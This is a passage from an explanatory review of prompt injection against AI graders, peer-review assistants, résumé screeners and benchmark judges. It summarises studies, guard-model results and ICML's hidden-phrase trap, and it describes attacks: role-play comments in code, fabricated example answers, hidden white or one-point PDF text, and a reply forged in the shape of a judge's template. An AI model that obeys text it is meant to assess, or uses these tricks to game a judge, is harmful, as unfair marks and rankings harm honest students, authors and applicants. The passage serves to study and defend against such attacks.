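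Newer models do better on general tests of prompt injection. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% for direct attacks in chat and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content an agent processes. Neither test involved grading, so neither shows whether fabricated examples would still sway these models.

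### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the grader what to ignore. Li and colleagues wrote three warnings for different places in the prompt. The first, placed before the answer, labelled everything between two markers as untrusted. The second, placed after the answer, listed common tricks to disregard, including fake rubrics and new roles. The third, placed after the rubric, was an instruction to use only the official criteria and the valid range of scores. A fourth version combined all three. Scores for honest answers changed by less than 1% on average.

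The attention measurements described earlier favour putting the warning before the answer, at least on Qwen3-4B. But the three warnings differed in wording as well as position, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. To find out which position works best, an operator would have to test the same warning in each position and compare the final scores.

Averaged over the five graders, the success rates were as follows. The last column shows the effect of PIGuard, a guard model discussed below.

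| Attack | No defence | Warning | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written orders | 66% | 46% | 8% |
| Refined orders | 37% | 22% | 8% |
| Fabricated examples | 68% | 65% | 18% |

Warnings helped some graders far more than others. Against hand-written orders, warnings cut the success rate on Qwen3-4B from 60% to 23%, but on Llama-3.1-8B only from 100% to 95%. On GPT-5 mini, the success rate of the fabricated examples rose from 65% to 73% with a warning. The rise may be chance, given how much that model's scores vary, but there is no sign that the warning helped.

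The warnings had almost no effect on the fabricated examples overall, probably because a warning works by specifying which requests the model should refuse, and the examples contain no requests. The examples change the standard the model uses for full marks, and the model applies that standard while following the teacher's instructions as it interprets them.

A small test with newer models suggests that the value of a warning depends on the grader. MPT Solutions' *students are adversaries red teaming an llm grader* describes 12 quiz answers with no correct content, including direct orders, role-play and pleas for sympathy. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 12 with or without a warning. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected all 12 with a warning but only 11 without one. The answer it accepted only repeated the rubric's language. A difference of one answer could easily be chance, but MPT Solutions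 sensibly recommends repeating the tests whenever someone switches to a cheaper model.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that checks text for attacks before or after the main model handles it. In a grading system, it can read each answer first and hold back anything suspicious. Its recall is the share of attacked answers that it catches. Li and colleagues report the following recall for their two best guards:

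| Attack | PIGuard | OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written orders | 94% | 96% |
| Refined orders | 88% | 7% |
| Fabricated examples | 78% | 3% |

OSS-Guard was slightly better than PIGuard at catching familiar orders and nearly useless against everything else. Li and colleagues explain that their hand-written orders follow common patterns, particularly role-play, which existing guards have learned to detect. A fabricated example has none of these features. It consists of a question, an answer and a marker's comment, each of which would look normal in a teacher's files, so a guard that searches for phrases about ignoring the rubric will find nothing. The list is an attack because a student wrote it and put it where an answer should be.

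PIGuard's recall was much higher, averaging 78%, but it varied widely by subject. On answers graded by GPT-5 mini, it caught 96% of the fabricated examples in chemistry and only 51% in earth science. Llama Guard caught practically none of the attacks. Meta designed it to detect harmful content in conversations, and a request for a better mark isn't harmful in that sense.

OSS-Guard follows a written policy describing what to look for, and changing the policy changed which attacks it missed. On GPT-5 mini's chemistry answers, one policy caught all the hand-written orders but only 2% of the refined ones. Another caught 71% of the hand-written orders and 63% of the refined ones, but it also flagged about 9% of honest answers, compared with under 3% for the first.

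PIGuard raised far fewer false alarms, roughly 4 per 1,000 honest answers in the test with hand-written orders. But if only 10 students in 1,000 inject an order, PIGuard would flag about 9 of them and about 4 honest students, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. In a class like the one in Taiwan, where nearly half the students tried to manipulate the grader, almost every flag would be right.

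The low success rates for PIGuard also assume that every flagged answer receives the score it would have had without the attack. In practice, someone must remove the injected text and grade the rest, or decide that the student forfeits the mark. Automatic removal is simple when the instruction stands alone at the end of an answer, but harder when the student has written it into the argument. If the system rejects flagged answers, a student flagged by mistake gets no mark until a teacher intervenes.

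## Instructions placed in the comments of student programs

Universities used software to mark programming exercises long before language models existed, and students found ways around it. The software usually runs unit tests, which call the student's code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. In *Smart Like a Fox* (2019), Kratzke looked for cheating among 192 students in two first-semester Java courses at Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The search began after one draft turned out to contain a line, unrelated to the exercise, that printed the configuration of the marking machine.

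The students made 3,344 submissions. Kratzke inspected 570, most of them because something looked odd, such as a sudden jump to full marks, and found 105 cases of four tricks:

- In 66 cases, the program contained a list of the test inputs with the expected answers and could solve nothing else.
- In 31, it produced the right output by a method that the exercise ruled out, such as a loop where the task required a function that calls itself.
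- In 6, it passed the work on to the teacher's own solution.
- In 2, it printed its own grade.

Since Kratzke went looking for suspicious submissions, these counts don't show how common cheating was.

### How submitted code reaches the marking program

The last two tricks were possible because the student's code and the marking code ran as one program. Both courses used Virtual Programming Lab, a plug-in for the Moodle learning platform. The plug-in compiles both pieces of code together, runs the result and reads the grade from the program's printed output. A sandbox protects the host machine but does not separate the student's code from the marking code.

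If a student misspelled a function's name, the compiler's error message quoted a line of the marking code that mentioned the teacher's solution, which was used for comparison. The student could then submit a program that called that solution. The marking code would compare the teacher's solution with itself, so the results would always match.

To print a grade, a student needed only the prefix that the plug-in looks for, which is in its public documentation. The submission printed a line awarding full marks and then ended the program before the tests could print the genuine grade. The forged score line in the Taiwanese course exploited the same weakness. Kratzke responded by preventing submissions from ending the program. The plug-in used only the last grade printed, which was then always the genuine one. Kratzke also recommended running the student's code and the marking code as separate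 processes, but knew of no unit-testing framework that did so.

Student code is difficult to isolate securely. In *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*, Gast, Felix and colleagues examined 11 systems that university courses, including some on computer security, used between October 2023 and February 2024. The systems ran student code in containers or virtual machines, as experts recommend, but the researchers could still compromise all 11.

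A language-model grader has the same weakness if its software also runs the student's code. The data science teacher at IIT Madras who invited students to sway a grader expected them to target the model. *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation*, the teacher's own account, describes a project that downloaded a script whenever the teacher ran it. The script edited the file where scores were stored, giving the student full marks regardless of the model's score, and let the student run commands on the teacher's system. The teacher lost more than a day repeating every evaluation.

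### What the compiler discards and the model reads

A language model can grade a program by reading its source file as text, without running it. The model receives the whole file, including the comments that programmers write for human readers and the names they give to variables and functions. A compiler discards the comments and treats the names as arbitrary labels, so a student can change the text the model reads without affecting what the program does.

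*The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) identifies three places to put a message in a program: the comments, the names, and text to print in a branch that can never run. In each case the program still compiles and gives the same output for every input, so unit tests can't detect the message or be affected by it.

A comment can mislead a grader without giving it an instruction. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put a two-word comment declaring the code correct at the top of programs from a coding contest. The share of wrong Python programs that GPT-4o recognised as wrong fell from 63% to 51%, and Llama-3.1-70B's share fell from about 84% to 58%. When comments described a different task from the one the program solved, GPT-4o accepted only 60% of correct Java programs, down from about 87%. An honest student who forgets to update an old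 comment might therefore lose marks too.

### Nine models and four languages

*The Compliance Paradox* tests 17 jailbreak methods on real student programs in C, C++, Java and Python. The team built 25,000 altered submissions but calculated its results from samples of 2,500 for the lighter models and 650 for the others. Each model marked the programs out of 100, with 60 marks for correctness, 30 for efficiency and 10 for format. A model failed if it gave the altered program over 15 marks more than it gave the clean copy. This test is much stricter than the one Li and colleagues used for short answers, which counted any rise.

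The failure rates above 95% come from one method, role play, in which a comment gives the grader the role of an unusually generous teacher. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures for how far the role-play rate exceeded each model's average.

| Model | Failures under role play | Average over all methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 36% |
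| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30% | 25% |

For GPT-5 the paper gives a difference of exactly zero, presumably because role play was the only method tried on it.

GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best by a wide margin, and some of their failures may not be successful attacks. The paper also reports a severity index, which averages the rises and falls in marks and triples any rise that turns a fail into a pass. GPT-5 Mini's index under role play was 0.6. If 29.5% of its marks rose by more than 15 points, those rises alone should add at least 4.4 to the index, so many other marks must have fallen. Either the model's marks varied a lot between runs or the comment sometimes counted against the student. The team set the models' temperature, which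 controls randomness, to zero to suppress such variation, but Hajizada and colleagues report that the GPT-5 models in their own tests did not accept a temperature below 1.

The title refers to the paper's explanation that training a model to follow instructions makes it a worse examiner. This may be partly right, but the results don't establish it, because the team did not compare versions of one model that differed only in this training. There is also no clear pattern by size. The model with 8 billion parameters did worst, and one with 120 billion did nearly best.

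The paper's own figures also cast doubt on its explanation of why failure rates differ between programming languages. GPT-5 failed on 91% of C++ programs but 62% of Python ones, and the paper attributes the gap to the long comments and headers of C++. But Java is wordy too, and GPT-5 had its lowest failure rate on it, at 60%. Gemma-3-27B did worst on Python.

### Which jailbreaks worked best

Much of the same team published an earlier version of this work, *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, December 2025). They adapted more than 20 jailbreak strategies, by their count, and tried them on six models. They withdrew the paper on 3 February 2026, stating that *The Compliance Paradox* had superseded its methods and results. The earlier figures are therefore provisional, but they compare the methods in more detail.

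Role play had by far the highest average success rate, at 88%. It reached 98% on GPT-4.1 mini and 97% on GPT-OSS-20B, and its lowest rate was 58%, on a small Gemma model. Comments that disguised the request as part of a research study ranked second. They succeeded on 97% of programs with GPT-4.1 mini and 81% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on no more than 39% with any of the four open models.

The abstract also singles out persuasion, but the results hardly support this emphasis. The four persuasion methods averaged 27%, slightly below the 31% average for all 17 methods in the results. Appeals to logic and evidence did worst of all, at 12%, and tended to lower the mark.

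Many of the middling success rates probably reflect chance variation between gradings, as some of the rates for short answers did. Eleven methods succeeded on 21% to 31% of programs, but their average effects on the mark ranged from a loss of about 6 to a gain of about 1.

Defenses can make a grader much more resistant to injected instructions. Hajizada and colleagues tested the notebook grader they use in a machine-learning course. Its software removes hidden characters from students' work and encloses the work in markers that students cannot forge. Six kinds of injection never raised GPT-4.1's marks on any of three questions. With GPT-4.1 mini, all six raised the mark on one question, by an average of 1 point out of 10, and none raised it on the other two. But the test did not include role play and used only one weak answer per question.

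### One broken program and three graders

Suppose an exercise worth 10 marks asks for a Java function that counts how often a letter occurs in a text. A student writes a sensible loop but leaves out a bracket, so the program doesn't compile. The student also adds a comment at the top asking for full marks. A fair mark for the attempt would be 3.

Three graders could mark it. The first is a language model alone, and the second awards marks only for passing unit tests. The third uses the model's mark, but ordinary code reduces anything above 4 to 4 if the program fails to compile or fails its tests. These are the resulting marks:

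| Grader | Model ignores the comment | Model follows the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3 | 10 |
| Unit tests alone | 0 | 0 |
| Model with a cap | 3 | 4 |

When the model grades alone, the comment can add seven marks. With the unit tests, the comment adds nothing, but the nearly correct loop also earns nothing. The cap preserves partial credit for the loop and limits the gain from the comment to one mark.

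The cap does not protect the grade once a program passes its tests. If the student fixes the bracket but leaves the code unreadable, a fair mark might be 7, but the comment could still raise it to 10.

*The Compliance Paradox* recommends a related check, flagging any submission where the model's mark and the test results differ too widely. Its experiments ran the grader without a compiler or tests, so they can't show how well either a flag or a cap would work in practice.

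### What makes the tests independent

The zeros in the table depend on students being unable to interfere with the tests, and Kratzke's cases show how easily they can. *ICLF* (2026), which describes a system for teaching programming through shared code repositories, notes that running the tests in a student's own repository proves little, because the student may have changed them. Developers of benchmarks for AI coding agents face the same problem. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by keeping the expected answers and the final verdict outside the environment where the submitted code runs.

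Random test inputs help against programs that merely list the known answers. Kratzke recommends giving a substantial share of the marks for passing tests with random inputs, while still aiming those inputs at likely mistakes, such as mishandling an empty text.

Asking a language model to invent tests and work through them in its reply is no substitute for running the code. When Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python programs, a comment declaring the code correct still reduced the share of wrong programs that the model recognised by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 without the tests. The model also became worse at recognising correct programs, even without the comment.

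### What the tests cannot judge

Tests compare outputs, so they show little about how a program produces them. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026) note in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* that unit tests rarely show why a solution fails and give no feedback on style, documentation or design. Some exercises also have no single correct output. Hajizada and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses one input to remove from a model of house prices, retrains the model and interprets the change in error. Several choices are defensible, and the right interpretation depends on the choice.

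These are the marks that teachers most want a language model to give, and the ones that a comment can still influence. *How to Trick Your AI TA* suggested deleting comments before the model sees the program. That would remove the easiest place for a message, but also the documentation that the student is supposed to be marked on. Messages in names and unreachable branches would remain.

Combining tests with a model doesn't guarantee sensible marks, even when nobody attacks the grader. Qiu and colleagues built such a system for a first-year engineering course in Australia and compared its marks with those of human tutors on 79 submissions. The correlation was −0.18, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the system's average mark was 60 out of 100, compared with about 81 for the tutors. They attribute the difference to different marking philosophies, but the prompts may have been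 too strict. If a model's marks differ this much from the tutors', a rule that flags large gaps between its marks and the test results would probably flag many honest students.

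## Hidden text in research papers and job applications

Research papers and résumés are usually PDFs, in which a writer can hide a message from human readers but leave it in plain text for a model. Comments in a student's program, by contrast, are visible to anyone who opens it.

### One file, two readings

A PDF stores the characters of a text along with their font, size, colour and position. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but software that extracts text for a model often keeps only the characters. Zhang and colleagues, who searched nearly 200,000 résumés for hidden text, list four ways to use this difference to hide text from human readers. An applicant can match the text to the background colour, shrink it to about one point, place it off the page or behind another element, or put it in a layer that the viewer does not display.

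A PDF can also embed a font that draws any shape for any character. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows a line that looks like a routine note about the conference a paper was submitted to, but whose underlying characters are an instruction to a model. Checking for pale or tiny text would not reveal the instruction.

Hidden text becomes visible when something changes its appearance without changing the characters. Selecting the text with the cursor reveals it, as a recording in Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows. Converting the file to a Word document can also reveal it.

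Other software turns each page into an image and reads the letters from the picture, which loses white text on a white page. The same hidden instruction can therefore reach one chatbot but not another. Rao and colleagues expected some models to read PDFs this way, so they also tested an instruction in small but visible French.

### Preprints that asked for praise

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on the server arXiv contained hidden requests for favourable reviews. The requests could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot. According to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers*, the preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science, and the journal Nature found 18 such preprints. The idea seems to have spread from a social media post by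 a Canada-based researcher at the chip company Nvidia.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 hidden prompts and reproduces their wording. Ten only demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave an outline for the review, with four major strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to admit. A review that followed this outline would probably look more genuine than one that only praised the paper.

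These counts are minimums, because a search finds only the wording that someone thinks to search for. Lin found no cases on SSRN, another preprint server, but one has since been found there. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, searched a PDF for the word "ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph. The box contained a request for a balanced but ultimately good review. The journal version did not include the box, but the publisher has retracted the paper.

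Authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. The Decoder reports that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and planned to withdraw a paper. The response at Waseda University in Tokyo was that hidden prompts counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) similarly calls the prompts a sting operation that affects only reviewers who are not doing their job.

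Lin replies that a real trap would contain a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as one to review a different paper. All 18 preprints contained instructions that favoured their authors. The prompts would also have made poor traps, because a favourable review looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. They can also affect people who follow the rules. Some publishers, including Springer Nature, allow limited use of AI in reviewing, and at a selective conference, a paper accepted because of false praise may displace a better one.

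That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared it scientific misconduct for authors to hide a prompt in a paper to obtain a favourable review, even though it had banned reviewers from using language models that year. Its statement, *Publication Ethics*, compares the practice to bribery, which is misconduct whether or not the reviewer is allowed to take the money. The statement explicitly permits hidden prompts that detect the use of language models.

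ICML found a handful of hidden prompts in papers it had already accepted. The conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, so ICML did not reject the papers, but it reported the authors to its board.

### Turning a rejection into an acceptance

Hiding a prompt that asks for praise is misconduct even when the prompt fails, as it sometimes does. When Lin asked a chatbot for critical comments, the hidden prompts did not change its output. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 13 models and 15 kinds of attack, in *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025).

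The experiment used 200 documents. Most were submissions to a 2025 machine-learning conference, but 30 were blank conference templates. The five commercial models reviewed only 50 of the 200. Each attack was in white, one-point type in the corner of the last page, and the MinerU converter extracted it with the rest of the text. The models then scored seven criteria from 0 to 5, and a total above 20 out of 35 counted as an acceptance.

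Some attacks disguised the demand with misspellings, symbols or fragments for the model to reassemble. Others presented the review as a different task, such as debugging software, or relied on persuasion and endorsements. The table shows how much these attacks raised the share of papers accepted, in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each attack.

| Model | Most effective attack | Average of 15 attacks |
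|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (22B) | 86 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 82 | 43 |
| Falcon 3 (10B) | 67 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 48 | 29 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 47 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 38 | 4 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 35 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | under 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 0 |

The 86-point rise came from a single attack on one model, Mistral Small. A second attack raised that model's acceptance rate by 85 points, but none of the other 13 raised it by more than 63, and three lowered it. Tulu 3's acceptance rate rose by exactly 35.35 points under 11 different attacks, perhaps because it then accepted every paper and the rate could rise no further.

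GPT-5 Mini's scores rose by as much as 1.8 points out of 35, but its overall acceptance rate did not change, so it would have appeared much more vulnerable in a study that counted any rise in score.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell into a "reasoning trap", in which skill at following complex instructions makes a model easier to fool with a disguised puzzle. The evidence for this is thin, because the 13-point rise corresponds to a net change of six papers out of 46, and the acceptance rate of GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, did not change.

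### How ICML caught its reviewers

In 2026, ICML used hidden text against reviewers. It had two policies on language models that year. One banned their use in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the work. ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who asked for the permissive policy.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the trap, which is based on the method of Rao and colleagues. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid in the PDF an instruction to include both in the review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time. The organisers searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer was pointing out the hidden text.

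ICML found 795 reviews written with language models by 506 people who had agreed not to use them. Of those people, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of drawing a given pair is about 1 in 14.4 billion.

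The chance of accusing an honest reviewer is higher, because a review can contain several of the phrases by coincidence. A review with *k* of them contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. The organisers drew their pair at random, regardless of what the reviewer would write, so the chance of a false match is the number of pairs in the review divided by 14.4 billion. Adding up these chances for all 53,000 or so reviews under the ban gives an upper limit on the chance of any false match.

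ICML put the chance of at least one false match at 1 in 10,000. That would allow for an average of about 27 pairs of phrases per review, and eight phrases make 28 pairs. The calculation doesn't depend on how people write, whereas a detector based on style can repeatedly flag someone who happens to write like a chatbot. *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, tested a version of the method on about 38,000 human-written reviews and found no false positives.

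The trap missed most of the rule-breaking. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after reviewing ended. Among those banned from using language models, 22.5% admitted using one, even though the survey excluded everyone who had been caught. The trap had flagged only 1.5% of the reviews under the ban.

Those percentages measure different things, and the people who answered may not be typical, but the large gap is easy to explain. Reviewers who paste their own notes into a chatbot for polishing break the ban without uploading the PDF. Others could remove the phrases or reword the reply, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless reviewers, those who uploaded the paper and pasted the answer.

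### Objections to the trap

*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay on the blog argmin.net, argues that ICML was policing a process that was already meaningless. The essay says that everyone involved knows conferences have a bad process for accepting papers, and that each proposed remedy makes the work more burdensome, which pushes more people towards language models. It also predicts that reviewers will check for watermarks the following year.

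The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) hid prompts in the papers it sent out for review in 2026, to enforce a ban on uploading papers to chatbots. Some reviewers found the prompts. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, noticed them while converting PDFs to Word. Auer assumed that the authors were cheating and initially rejected the first paper. He learned that the conference had added the prompts after he found more in a second paper and saw a discussion on Reddit. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers by the same mistake.

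The most serious practical objection to organisers hiding text in papers seems to be that reviewers may penalise authors who have done nothing wrong. Conferences have taught reviewers to treat hidden text as a sign of misconduct, and a reviewer may not be able to tell whether an author or an organiser put it there. The NeurIPS committee says it has been telling reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this helps only if the reviewer contacts the committee before deciding.

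Auer also objects to the suspicion behind the trap: "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. She calls hidden prompts a poor mechanism that puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. ICML's random draw of phrases gave honest reviewers some protection, which NeurIPS would lack if every paper asked for the same phrases. The committee declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the prompts less effective.

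Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from chatbots. A penalty is easier to justify at ICML than at NeurIPS because everyone under ICML's ban had either chosen it or said they would accept it.

### Why a model might refuse a mark but include a phrase

In the Wharton experiment, injected demands for full marks barely changed the scores that most frontier models gave. But most of the models that ICML tested obeyed an instruction to include two phrases in their reviews. This may be because a model can include the phrases and still write an honest, critical review, whereas giving full marks to weak work would violate the marking criteria.

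Rao and colleagues instructed models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to begin a review with an invented citation. When the instruction was in white text, the models complied 98.6% of the time. Lin cites this result as evidence that attacks on peer review can be highly effective, but the figure measures only how often the citation appeared, not whether the reviews became more favorable. In Lin's own test, the user's request for criticism prevailed over a hidden instruction to give praise.

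An invented citation does some harm, though, because it puts a false statement in the review, and the models included it anyway. Requests for citations also worked better than requests for obscure technical terms or set opening words, although none of these conflicted with the task.

Another possible explanation is that training doesn't cover requests for certain wording, which look like ordinary formatting instructions, even if it protects commercial models against well-known attacks, as Li and colleagues suspect. The two outcomes are also hard to compare, because a phrase is either present or absent, while a verdict depends on several scores.

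A fair test would give the same models the same papers and vary only what the hidden instructions required. None of these studies did that, so the hypothesis remains plausible but unproven. The cause matters less to conferences than the weakness itself, which is that models follow instructions in documents they are supposed to assess. ICML's trap depends on the same weakness that lets authors cheat, so if developers eliminate it, organisers will also lose a way to catch reviewers who use models.

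### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants hid text before employers used language models. They put keywords from the job advertisement in white type so that software searching for those words would rank their résumés higher. An executive at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, quoted by Fortune (2024), said this works but might account for only 10% to 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

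Estimates of how often job applications contain hidden text range from 1% to about 10%. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, gives 1% for the hiring platform Greenhouse and about 10% for the résumés that ManpowerGroup scans with AI. ManpowerGroup later told The Independent that its figure applied to résumés scanned by one new system, and that the share across all its résumés was probably in single digits.

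Zhang and colleagues' figure of about 1% is better documented. In the part of their data that goes back to 2019, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. They suspect applicants grew more cautious as employers became aware of the trick. Most early cases were hidden skills and experience, which is still the most common type.

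Two detectors produced these results. The first looks for text that is very small, close to the background colour or almost without ink, then asks GPT-5 whether the suspicious passages are attempts at manipulation. The second gives GPT-5 the page images and the extracted text, and asks what appears only in the text. The second costs over 100 times as much per résumé, so Zhang and colleagues used the first for the full count.

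They call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound, but the true rate could be lower or higher. About 14% of the cheaper detector's flags were false alarms, and correcting for these would lower the estimate to 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they examined 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But finding none in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, so hidden text could be several times more common than they estimated.

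General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did much worse. In a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 contained hidden text. Two of the detectors caught at most 7% of those 100. A third detector caught 87%, but over 99% of its flags were wrong. A hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a résumé, so a detector has to check whether the text is visible to a person.

### What an added sentence does to a ranking

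Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested whether adding text to a résumé changes which applicant ranks first. They had GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. One applicant's résumé also contained either a sentence calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified or an order to rank the candidate above the others. The text was not visually hidden, so the experiment measures how models respond to it once they have read it.

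When all ten had equal experience, the results were as follows.

| Model and addition | Average places gained | Share of rankings improved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, order | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini, praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini, order | 2.4 | 60% |

DeepSeek's gains are close to the maximum. Among ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so a candidate who always came first would gain 4.5 places on average. GPT-4o mini responded far more to the instruction than to the praise, although the instruction openly conflicted with fair ranking. This is evidence against the idea that such a conflict alone makes models refuse, at least for an older model that may have had little training against such instructions.

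Candidates with more experience did not reliably stay ahead of those who injected an instruction. In a pool where half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five, the instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini.

The advantage disappeared as more applicants used the same trick, approaching zero with DeepSeek once about 80% did. Arithmetic explains much of this. If *m* of ten equal candidates add the text and all move above the rest, their average gain is (10 − *m*)/2 places, which is 4.5 for one candidate, 1 for eight and 0 for all ten. If only about 1% of real applicants hide text, most of those who do will compete with few others using the trick.

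Real hiring software may respond differently. Zhang and colleagues note that it typically sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and often matches those against keywords. A hidden instruction may not fit any field, but a hidden skill does, which could explain why applicants favour keywords. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* also say that hidden prompts do not affect the software's decisions. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark with nine ways of hiding text, counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes, which addresses part of this uncertainty.

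Applicants' own stories are weak evidence that hidden prompts work. One graduate told the New York Times that about 60 applications with an ordinary résumé led to one interview, and about 30 with hidden prompts led to six. The two batches went out at different times, and nobody knows how many of those employers used a language model.

### What employers do when they find it

Employers respond to hidden text in different ways. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and rejects those candidates. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, noticed a hidden instruction only after turning a résumé's text black, and phoned the applicant to discuss it. The applicant, who had got the idea from TikTok, did not get the job. Taylor says some managers see such tricks as a stroke of genius and others as deceit.

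ManpowerGroup keeps updating its software to catch new methods, but it discovers some only after applicants have used them. One applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a photograph.

Rejecting everyone a detector flags would be unfair to some honest applicants. The false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' study included decorative text in the background colour and fragments left by file converters. With their cheaper detector, automatic rejection would have wrongly turned away about one in seven flagged applicants.

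## Answers that imitate the grader's own template

Two students in the Taiwanese course copied sentences from the teacher's prompt so that their submissions seemed to end early. The trick resembles SQL injection, in which a quotation mark can close a text field early. Unlike a database, which follows exact rules about where a field ends, a language model may treat an inexact copy of the boundary as real.

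### A constant reply that outscored real chatbots

Developers compare chatbots on automatic benchmarks, where a language model, called the judge, grades their answers. A high ranking brings publicity, which gives developers a reason to cheat. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how high a cheating entry could score by submitting "null models", programs that gave the same reply to every question.

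One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 questions. Its judge, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, saw each question with two answers labelled m and M, one from the entrant and one from a reference model. The judge had to reply with only the label of the better answer.

Zheng and colleagues first tried replies that praised themselves, and a direct override that told the judge which label to print. These won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a reply in the shape of the judge's own template. This diagram describes its parts and shows who wrote each line of the resulting prompt:

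```
PROGRAM    the question
PROGRAM    answer m: the rival's answer
PROGRAM    answer M:
ENTRANT       text shaped like the end of answer M
ENTRANT       an order to disregard the answers above
ENTRANT       a new question that asks for no output
ENTRANT       new answer M: blank
ENTRANT       new answer m: blank
PROGRAM    the real end of answer M
PROGRAM    the request to name the better answer
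```

A judge that treats the forged part as real processes a question that requires no output and two equally good blank answers. GPT-4 tended to pick whichever answer came first, and the forged list puts M first. The same reply still worked when the benchmark swapped the order of the entrant and the rival, apparently because it overwrote the rival's answer.

To strengthen the forgery, Zheng and colleagues put a string of mostly meaningless fragments in front of it. A program changed the fragments at random and kept the changes that made the judge likelier to choose the reply. For AlpacaEval, it ran for 384 steps on ten questions from a public collection, so it never saw the benchmark's own questions. The same GPT-4 version judged all three benchmarks:

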